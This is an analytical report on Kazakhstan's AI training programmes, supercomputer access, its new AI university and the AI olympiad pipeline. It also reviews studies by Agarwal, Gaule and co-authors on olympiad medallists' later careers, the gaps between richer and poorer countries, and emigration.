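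### The programmes in numbers

The government can point to far more than a week of contests. The table compares its main programmes with their aims.

| Programme | Aim | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Sana, AI courses for university students | 650,000 students | 706,023 certificates for the first stage and 67,264 for the second |
| National training goal | One million people with AI skills in five years | About 831,000 course completions in three large programmes, with unknown overlap |
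| Alem.ai, the AI centre in Astana | 10,000 specialists a year and AI exports of $5 billion by 2029 | Open since October 2025; IT exports of all kinds above $1 billion |
| National supercomputers | Three | Two running, one in preparation |
| Qazaq AI Research University (QAIRU) | 600 students and trainees in the first year | Open since September |
| Tomorrow School, a free programming and AI school for adults | Campuses in 14 regions | Campuses in 12 regions; 493 students admitted in Astana since 2024 |
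| AI in small rural schools | 500 schools in the pilot phase | Ten schools due to start in September |

AI-Sana has exceeded its original target by about 9 per cent. More than 390,000 students had already finished a foundation course by August 2025. The courses are compulsory at every university, as El.kz's *New university subject focused on AI to appear in Kazakhstan* (2025) reported. This made the target easier to reach, and it means that a certificate perhaps shows little more than that the student completed the course.

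The second stage is a better sign of interest. According to GOV.KZ, 104,459 students from 106 universities took part, and 64 per cent of them earned a certificate. The programme also has 442 AI projects for state companies and priority industries. The ministry describes them all as "being tested and implemented", so it is unclear how many are in use.

The million-person goal depends heavily on AI-Sana. Its first-stage certificates, the 70,000 people who finished courses on Astana Hub's learning platform in 2026 and some 55,000 civil servants add up to about 831,000. The ministry also wants 250,000 users for AI Corporate, a course for company employees due to start in the autumn. That would bring the total to

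831,000 + 250,000 = 1,081,000.

Kazakhstan could therefore reach its five-year goal in about two years. But a student who took courses in two programmes would count twice, and someone who opens an account on a platform may not have learned anything. It also isn't clear which courses the government counts towards the million.

Tomorrow School teaches far fewer people in much more depth. AI-Sana has issued over 1,400 first-stage certificates for every student Tomorrow School has admitted in Astana. Applicants to the school go through 26 days of intensive training before an 18-month course with more than 50 projects. By October, 79 of the 493 students (16 per cent) had found IT jobs during the course, though many were still studying and nearly half of all students already had some kind of job.

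Tech Orda, which gives adults vouchers for private IT schools, has the best employment figures. About 11,500 people have completed it since 2022. Ninety per cent of "economically active" graduates have jobs, and their average pay is 49 per cent above the national average. These figures show results beyond enrolment, so they deserve more weight than the certificates.

These figures still don't show how much the training helped. People who apply for a programming course are probably more ambitious than average, and IT jobs pay well in most countries. The employment rate also counts only "economically active" graduates. If 1,500 of the 11,500 graduates were not in the labour force, 9,000 would have jobs, or 78 per cent of everyone who finished. If the analysis relies on Kazakh employment records, it may also leave out graduates who moved abroad, the group the government most needs to know about.

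### Who may use the supercomputers

Kazakhstan has built up a lot of computing power quickly. The Alem.Cloud supercomputer started in July 2025 with 512 NVIDIA H200 chips, and Al-Farabium followed in Almaty that October, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Supercomputer and Data Center to Boost National AI Infrastructure*. The government gives Alem.Cloud's speed as up to two exaflops, or two billion billion calculations a second. This figure fits the low-precision arithmetic that AI models tolerate, at which each H200 reaches almost 0.004 exaflops and 512 of them reach about two. Alem.Cloud is many times slower at the more precise arithmetic that climate models use.

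The planned start date for the third machine, in Kosshy near Astana, has shifted. In April, Mussin told a government meeting that it would start in November and be three times as powerful as Al-Farabium. In June, Forbes.kz reported that it would start in October. On 23 October, Tokayev said it was still in preparation. A November start would be a minor delay and would match Mussin's original date.

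Kazakhstan Today's *В Косшы запустят суперкомпьютерный кластер на базе NVIDIA B300* (2026) reported that Kazakhtelecom's computing capacity would grow fourfold. This agrees with Mussin's figure if Al-Farabium is the company's current machine, because adding three times the existing capacity would quadruple the total.

Yerbol Absalyamov, executive director of Nazarbayev University's Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI), asked at a public meeting in July 2025 how the state would distribute and manage the new supercomputers. He called for clear and transparent conditions of use (ISSAI, 2025).

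Absalyamov's institute would like some of that computing time, so he had an interest in the answer. He also knew the problem well. The institute had developed a Kazakh language model, and it had built its own server because suitable hardware was hard to get in Kazakhstan.

With 512 chips, Alem.Cloud could serve only 512 people at a time if each user got one, as each student did at the Beijing olympiad. It also has to run alem.gpt, an assistant that helps people use government services, and the ministry has promised access to students of the new AI university. Training a large language model can occupy hundreds of chips for weeks, so a single project could easily leave no chips for anyone else.

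Officials have since answered Absalyamov only in part. Mussin said in April 2026 that Al-Farabium was running at full capacity, and Tokayev said in October that Kazakh companies and researchers were using both machines. Neither gave the researchers' share or explained how a university applies for time. The lack of published rules is more serious when a machine is full, because time given to one user is unavailable to others. The universities are meanwhile developing their own 42-petaflop network, which may reduce some of the demand for the two machines.

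### The AI university

The government had planned for classes at QAIRU to begin on 1 September. By 4 September the university had opened and held its first press conference, and *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* was reporting on its first intake. The rector, Sapar Toksanov, said it had taken four months to get from the idea to the first students. The idea is older than that, since *The Times of Central Asia* had earlier reported plans to open an AI university in 2025.

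The science minister, Sayasat Nurbek, said QAIRU planned 600 places for its first year (Pokidaev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rolls Out AI Education From School to University*). Of these, 400 were for bachelor's students (308 on state grants), 100 for master's students, and 100 for employees of the sovereign wealth fund taking a business course. QAIRU has not announced how many people enrolled.

The bachelor's degree takes three years. Students have to build a simple working product after the first year, create services in teams in the second and finish with a project of their own. Toksanov said he didn't want students to see AI as a separate discipline, which is much like Mussin's advice. But it will be difficult for students to learn physics or biology in depth in three years while also studying AI and building a product.

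Foreign partners are a large part of the plan. In July, the news site 365info.kz (2026) reported that Kazakhstan was creating the university with partners including Carnegie Mellon University, a leading American centre for AI. In September, however, the university said only that it planned to develop cooperation with Carnegie Mellon. Its links with companies are further along. Lenovo has opened a campus there for work on computer vision, and Samsung has helped to design a course. The three research laboratories had not yet opened.

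Nurbek also named MBZUAI among the few institutions that already use AI throughout teaching, research and administration. Kazakhstan took over from Abu Dhabi as host of the olympiad in March, and in September it opened a university based partly on Abu Dhabi's model.

### From the classroom to the national team

The route to Kazakhstan's national team is new and still takes in few pupils. El.kz's *Astana hosts 1st ever Republican Olympiad on AI among schoolchildren* (2025) describes its start in May 2025, when 40 pupils from grades 9 to 12 came to Astana for AI Olymp. They sat two five-hour rounds, almost as long as those of the international contest, and heard lectures from AI specialists. Half of the pupils won medals, and the best 12 went on to training camps.

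Mussin said at the time that AI Olymp was the beginning of systematic work, not a one-off. The federation ran another selection in 2026.

The final stage did not grow between the two years, perhaps because 40 students are as many as the trainers can handle. The number of entrants to the 2026 online round would better show how many teenagers want to take part, but the federation doesn't seem to have published it.

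Other programmes serve pupils outside the olympiad team. TUMO Astana, a free centre for 12- to 18-year-olds, teaches programming, robotics and generative AI alongside film and music. Alem.ai Battle, a national contest for AI projects, received 830 applications in 2026 and reserved five of the 20 places in its final for school students, according to El.kz's *From cancer and diabetes diagnostics to a super-platform for teachers* (2026). Unlike olympiad contestants, entrants choose their own problem and must persuade a jury that the result is useful.

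Progress in ordinary schools is harder to follow, because the government has announced some of it twice. In August 2025, the education minister at the time said that AI would enter the digital literacy and informatics courses that September, according to El.kz's *Kazakh schoolchildren to study AI from new academic year* (2025). A year later, a new minister, Zhuldyz Suleimenova, said the coming school year would include AI in the same two subjects. She may have meant an expanded version, or the first attempt may have reached fewer schools than planned.

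In the rural pilot, ten small schools in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions were to begin using AI tools with fourth-graders on 1 September 2026. The pilot was to have 50 schools in November and add 300 in January. The full pilot of 500 would reach fewer than one in five of the country's more than 2,600 small rural schools.

This is only distantly related to the olympiad, but it probably matters more for most children. A village school may have nobody who can teach informatics well. If the software works, some of its pupils will at least discover they like the subject, and a few may enter a national selection that city students currently have a much better chance of winning.

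### Keeping people and selling research

The Astana Times reported experts' view that Kazakhstan's success would depend less on attracting talent than on keeping it, turning research into products and education into innovation. A year earlier, Absalyamov had similarly wanted the country to attract and keep young AI specialists, and to put more trust in the professionals it already had.

Kaliazhdarov does not think Kazakhs who move abroad are lost to the country. In his view, they motivate younger people, invest at home and sometimes return with experience. The federation itself is a good example, since it grew out of a 2022 meeting between the country's leaders and Digital Nomads Kazakhstan, a group of young professionals at the world's largest IT companies. Many of them were former olympiad contestants.

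But the emigrants at that meeting were those who had kept in touch, so it can't show how common it is for emigrants to lose touch. Research on former medallists is a better guide because it follows people whether or not they stay in contact.

The federation's own advertising also promotes international careers. El.kz's article presents internships, international teams and high-paying jobs as reasons for parents to support the hobby, and mentions Google, Meta and Amazon. A Kazakh student won the country's first gold medal at the university programming finals in 2023, but as a member of the team from Harbour.Space, a university based in Barcelona.

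Zhaslan Madiyev, now the AI minister, came closest to an official reply at the 2025 national olympiad, when he told contestants that the government's task was to create conditions for their knowledge and potential "to develop in Kazakhstan". The ministry's programmes follow from this aim, since someone with access to a supercomputer, a research job and investors in Astana has less reason to leave. Whether they persuade people to stay will depend on salaries and jobs that a school contest can't supply.

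The government has also tried to attract foreigners. In 2025 it hoped to bring in up to 10,000 AI specialists a year through Alem.ai, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Seeks to Attract 10,000 AI Specialists Annually*. The nearest published figure for late 2026 is the more than 240 people who had come with Network School, a company that combines education with a community for technology workers and is moving its headquarters to Astana. Its founder, Balaji Srinivasan, expects thousands more. He also promised to help people from Kazakhstan find jobs "in the global market", which would not necessarily keep them in the country.

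The ministry called Network School a new Kazakh "unicorn", a private company worth more than a billion dollars, because investors valued it at two billion. This is weak evidence of commercial success, since the company and its investors came from abroad. A better example is Higgsfield, a generative video company that also sponsored the olympiad and that, according to the ministry, has 40 million users.

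The government expected Alem.ai to help raise exports of AI products to $5 billion by 2029. In October 2026, Tokayev said that exports of all IT services had passed $1 billion. Even if all of that had come from AI, exports would have to grow fivefold in about three years, or by 71 per cent a year. Ordinary software surely makes up much of the total, so AI exports would have to grow even faster.

### What the olympiad added

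Most of these programmes are older than the decision to hold the olympiad in Astana, so they can't be effects of it. Computer Weekly reported that the ministry approved a five-year AI plan in 2024. AI-Sana, Alem.ai, both working supercomputers and the first national AI olympiad all date from 2025. These programmes help to explain why Kazakhstan wanted the olympiad and could take it on so quickly.

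The Times of Central Asia reasonably concluded from this that Kazakhstan's medals and training programmes gave the event a stronger domestic connection than a one-off technology showcase would have had. That connection makes it more likely that a teenager who became interested in AI in August had somewhere to pursue it in September, though it doesn't show how many such teenagers there were.

The official figures don't show the effect of hosting. They count certificates, chips and university places, which the state provides and which would have increased in 2026 with or without the olympiad. Estimating the effect would require comparing Kazakhstan with a similar country that did not host. If, for example, entries to the national selection rose from 1,000 to 1,500 in Kazakhstan by 2027 and from 1,000 to 1,400 in the other country, hosting would account for perhaps 100 of Kazakhstan's 500 extra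 entrants, and general excitement about AI for the rest.

Finding the other country is awkward, though. Uzbekistan is the obvious choice, but it hosted the informatics olympiad in the same month.

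## Studies of earlier olympiads: later careers and emigration

The students who competed in Astana are too young to have careers, so evidence on what olympiad contestants go on to do has to come from older contests. Most of it concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, and much of that comes from the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule and their co-authors. Their data are unusually good, but they may be inclined to think well of olympiads. Agarwal and Gaule founded the Global Talent Fund, a non-profit that ran a training programme for olympiad students, and one co-author, Geoff Smith, was president of the mathematical olympiad's board.

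### What a score predicts

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed the 4,710 people who last competed in the mathematical olympiad between 1981 and 2000. They recorded who later earned a doctorate in mathematics, how many mathematics papers each person had published by 2015 and how often those papers were cited. They also recorded who received either of two rare honours, an invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians or the Fields Medal.

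The maximum score is 42 points. After adjusting for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictors. A ten-point lead therefore corresponded to a chance of a doctorate about 10 percentage points higher, a large difference given that only about 22 per cent of all contestants earned one.

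Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments. This figure is based on very few people, because only about nine of the contestants (0.2 per cent) won the medal.

None of this shows that the olympiad made anyone a mathematician. Imagine 200 contestants, half of whom have done mathematics for fun since primary school. Of these 100 enthusiasts, 60 per cent will become mathematicians whatever happens at the contest, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The enthusiasts have also practised more, so 80 of them win medals and only 20 of the others do. The number of future mathematicians among the 100 medallists is then

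80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 50,

and among the 100 students without medals it is

20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.1 = 20.

Medallists are two and a half times as likely to become mathematicians, although the contest changed nobody's plans.

The medal cut-offs allow a better test. In 2000, contestants with 30 points got gold and those with 29 got silver, though there was hardly any difference between them. If a better medal helps a career, outcomes should jump at the cut-off. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) reports no sign of a jump in the chance of a doctorate. But everyone in the sample had already trained for the olympiad and taken part in it, so the comparison can't show what the training or the trip did for them.

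The same paper cites a study of Brazil's olympiad for public schools, which found that an honourable mention made both the winners and their schoolmates more confident. About 18 million students take part in that contest, so a small effect on each of them could matter more to the country than a large effect on the few it sends to international olympiads.

The strongest evidence on training comes from an experiment in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (2026). Agarwal and Gaule randomly assigned 620 students from 44 countries, all nominated by their national olympiad organisations, to either an 18-week online course or an e-book and study plan on the same material. The course group did better, and because assignment was random, greater enthusiasm can't explain the difference.

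The course raised exam results by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 56th percentile. Roughly half of the students offered the course barely took part, and only 15 per cent stayed fully engaged. For the fully engaged students, the estimated gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 75th percentile.

The gains were larger in capital cities and in countries with strong olympiad traditions. A free online course for all of Kazakhstan might therefore help students in Astana more than those in villages. The students sat the exam about 20 weeks after the course began, so the experiment provides good evidence that training teaches mathematics, but not yet any evidence about careers.

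### Equal scores, unequal careers

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score in the same year. If the gap in careers between richer and poorer countries were due only to weaker problem-solving at 18, it should disappear among students with equal scores. The comparison shows what tends to happen to talented students after somebody has found them but, again, it doesn't show whether the olympiad helped them.

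It did not. The table compares contestants from poorer countries with equal scorers from high-income ones.

| Income group of country | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 points lower | 34% fewer | 56% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 10 points lower | 19% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Upper-middle | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 17% fewer |

About 26 per cent of contestants from high-income countries earned a mathematics doctorate, so a gap of 15 percentage points is very large. Scoring 14 more points at the olympiad would make about the same difference.

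The percentages for publications and citations are somewhat too high, because Agarwal and Gaule read them directly from a model that uses logarithms. The model's coefficient for publications in low-income countries is −0.337. Since e to the power of −0.337 is 0.71, the gap is 29 per cent. The same correction reduces the citation gap from 56 to 43 per cent. Both gaps refer to the count plus one, because zero has no logarithm. These are still big differences between people who were equally good at 18.

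Equal scores may not mean equal talent, though. A student from a poor country might have trained harder to reach the same score, perhaps because a medal was the best route to a good university, and might never have wanted to be a mathematician. Agarwal and Gaule take this possibility seriously, but they point out that richer countries presumably have better training camps and materials, which would instead raise their students' scores relative to their talent.

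Another possibility is that the medallists lost to mathematics became physicists or engineers. Employment data give little support to this for the poorest countries, whose medallists were no more likely than others to work in another academic field. Medallists from upper-middle-income countries were about 8 percentage points more likely to do so.

The World Bank classed Kazakhstan as lower-middle-income in 2000 and now classes it as upper-middle-income. If the old pattern still holds, a Kazakh medallist today faces a fairly small disadvantage, and part of it may just reflect medallists moving into another science. But these are averages over dozens of countries, and Kazakhstan could easily be an exception.

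### Moving abroad

Medallists who succeed abroad do less for Kazakhstan's laboratories than those who succeed at home. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, looked up where about 2,200 medallists from the same two decades were living in 2016. They counted medallists as migrants if they no longer worked in the country they had represented.

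After adjustment for score, country and year, those who had moved to the United States had about 5.2 times as many publications, weighted by citations, as those who stayed at home. The ratio was 2.8 for those who had moved to Britain and 3.2 for those who had moved to other countries. Of those who stayed, 0.8 per cent had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians. The chance of having done so was 5.2 percentage points higher for migrants to the United States.

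Moving probably explains only part of this. American universities choose whom they admit and hire, and a medallist who does excellent work at home may get an American job because of it. By 2016 that person would count as a productive migrant, even though the work came before the move.

Another problem is that Agarwal and colleagues could trace only 55 per cent of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. Academics are easy to find online, so the untraced medallists had probably left mathematics more often than the others. If 100 traced stayers average 60 citations each and 100 untraced people average none, the combined average is 30. Migrants who average 150 citations would then appear to have five times as many as stayers, when they have only two and a half times as many as the stayers who were traced.

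The researchers also surveyed 610 recent contestants from 76 countries about their university choices. Among those from developing countries, 66 per cent most wanted to study in the United States, but only 25 per cent did. Just 11 per cent wanted to study in their own country, but 51 per cent did.

Money seems to be the main obstacle. Among respondents from developing countries, 57 per cent gave tuition or living costs as a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Only 11 to 15 per cent of respondents said the same of the immigration climate. When the researchers asked people to choose between a better university without funding and a slightly lower-ranked one with it, those from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely to choose the one with funding.

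The survey may not represent all contestants, because it reached them through national olympiad organisations. Some organisations didn't pass it on, and contestants who still read emails from a former coach may be more attached to mathematics than the others.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the scientific output of each future group of contestants would rise by 42 per cent if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could. This assumes that moving causes the whole difference in productivity, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

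The estimate is also for the world as a whole. A Kazakh mathematician who moves to Boston and publishes five times as much adds to science, but Kazakhstan may gain little unless they return, collaborate with people at home or invest there, as the federation's general secretary hopes. The survey is rather worrying for a country that wants to keep its medallists, because many who stay seem to do so for lack of money, and a generous scholarship from a foreign university could lead them to leave.

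If students will accept a lower-ranked university in return for funding, the government could probably persuade some to choose a good Kazakh one by offering a full scholarship and access to a supercomputer. Kazakhstan's Bolashak programme instead pays for postgraduate study abroad on condition that graduates return to the country to work.

### Where Kazakh medallists go

No published study seems to follow Kazakhstan's olympiad medallists into their careers. The nearest thing to data comes from Nazarbayev University's *Four NU Students Congratulated by the President of Kazakhstan on Their Achievements*. It reports that President Tokayev met 24 medallists in six subjects, including mathematics and informatics, and that four of them were about to start at the university, in Astana.

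That is one in six, and the other 20 may have gone abroad or to another Kazakh university, or may still have been at school. A place at a university in Astana also shows only where a student's career begins, since many people emigrate after their first degree.

Local research has focused more on how students win than on their later careers or emigration. *The Antecedents of Olympiad Success for Science Olympiad Competitors*, a thesis from Nazarbayev University, uses records from a specialised school in Astana to test whether grades, test scores and advanced courses predict success. A school with such detailed records could also survey its former students about where they live and what work they do.

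The state could do the same for the whole country. It must know who the medallists are, because it gave them and their teachers cash prizes, orders and medals in August 2026, according to StanRadar's *Казахстан и мировые школьные олимпиады* (2026), a commentary on a Central Asian news site. The education ministry had presented that summer's results as proof of how well Kazakh schools prepare their students. A list of where the medallists of 2010 work today would be better evidence of what the country gets from them.

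### How to study hosting

There also seems to be no study that isolates the effect of hosting an olympiad. The nearest local precedent is the ICPC World Finals, held in Astana in 2024. El.kz called them a "reputational breakthrough" but gave no figures from before and after. Such figures would need careful interpretation, because the first Kazakh world champion won in 2023, before the country hosted the finals.

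Older events would be more useful to study, because any effect of hosting on careers should be visible by now. Kazakhstan hosted the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2010 and the International Olympiad in Informatics in 2015, and a 16-year-old who became interested in mathematics in 2010 is now 32.

A good study would cover many host countries, since any one of them could have done well for reasons other than hosting. A government that offers to pay for an olympiad probably cares about science already, so the fairest comparison is with countries that hosted the same olympiad about ten years later. Those countries were presumably just as ambitious but had not yet hosted during the years compared.

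The countries should also have similar populations and incomes. *Medal Factories*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Lee, found that these two factors explain about half of the variation in how well countries do at science olympiads. Because the other half is unexplained, there is good reason to match countries on their earlier results too.

For each country, researchers would need figures for at least five years before the event and fifteen after it. At first they could count entrants to the national selection. Later they could look at university courses, doctorates and jobs, and record how many former finalists live in the country at ages 25 and 30. They would have to trace the people who left, or the study would repeat the problem with the missing medallists.

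A study of Kazakhstan alone would have very few people to compare. The national AI selection began in 2025 and has 40 finalists a year, so at most 80 people reached the final before the country hosted. If a study compared them with 200 finalists from the following five years, and about half of each group stayed in Kazakhstan, the shares would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Counting entrants instead of finalists would give a much larger sample, but it would measure interest rather than careers.

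Comparing Kazakhstan with 20 similar countries that did not host would help show whether the olympiad increased entries. If entries grew by half in Kazakhstan after 2026, but at least as fast in five of the other 20 countries, the comparison would give no reason to credit the olympiad.

The late change of host makes Kazakhstan a better case than most for studying the effects of hosting. Countries usually plan for years to host, so the effects of the event are hard to separate from those of everything else they do to prepare. Kazakhstan got this olympiad at four months' notice because of a war elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates, which the IOAI had chosen but which did not host, would be an excellent comparison if the war hadn't affected so much else there.

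### From mathematics to AI

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence is three years old, far too young for a study of later careers like *Invisible Geniuses*. Of the mathematics contestants who earned a doctorate in the subject, 90 per cent had done so within 13 years of their last olympiad. At that pace, researchers could not make a comparable count until 2037 for the students who competed in Burgas, or until 2039 for those in Astana.

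Informatics is the closest subject to artificial intelligence with a longer olympiad history. Agarwal and colleagues traced the top 100 scorers from each of five olympiads held in 2000. In the informatics group, 46 per cent had earned a doctorate in some field, compared with 65 per cent in mathematics and 66 per cent in physics and chemistry. Medallists from the five olympiads won 5 per cent of major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. Mathematics contestants accounted for 82 per cent of these wins, and informatics contestants won ten prizes.

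The overall share depends a good deal on which prizes one counts. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), a later version of the paper, puts it at 10 per cent of the most prestigious prizes. The Fields Medal also favours people who do their best work early, since it goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under.

Informatics probably looks weaker partly because doctorates and prizes are poor measures of success in computing. Vitalik Buterin won a bronze medal at the informatics olympiad and later created Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. Three members of OpenAI's founding team had competed in olympiads. Many of the best jobs in AI are at companies that don't require a doctorate and publish only part of their research, so a study of IOAI medallists that counted papers would miss much of their work.

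An IOAI medal may also be a weaker signal than a mathematics medal, at least for now. In many countries, mathematics contests have drawn on large numbers of schools for decades, while few students have had the chance to enter an AI olympiad, and some of the most talented have probably never heard of it. AI systems also do a growing share of research, so the link between teenage problem-solving and scientific careers in the 1980s and 1990s may be weaker for the students of 2026.

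The gap between richer and poorer countries is more likely to carry over. Among the top scorers across all five subjects in 2000, 64 per cent of those from high-income countries earned a doctorate, compared with 59 per cent from upper-middle-income countries and 53 per cent from poorer ones. These figures cover only 500 people and a single year, but they show the same pattern as the mathematics results.

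The gap could be even wider in AI, because training large models takes hundreds of processors, while a mathematician can do good work almost anywhere with a library and an internet connection.
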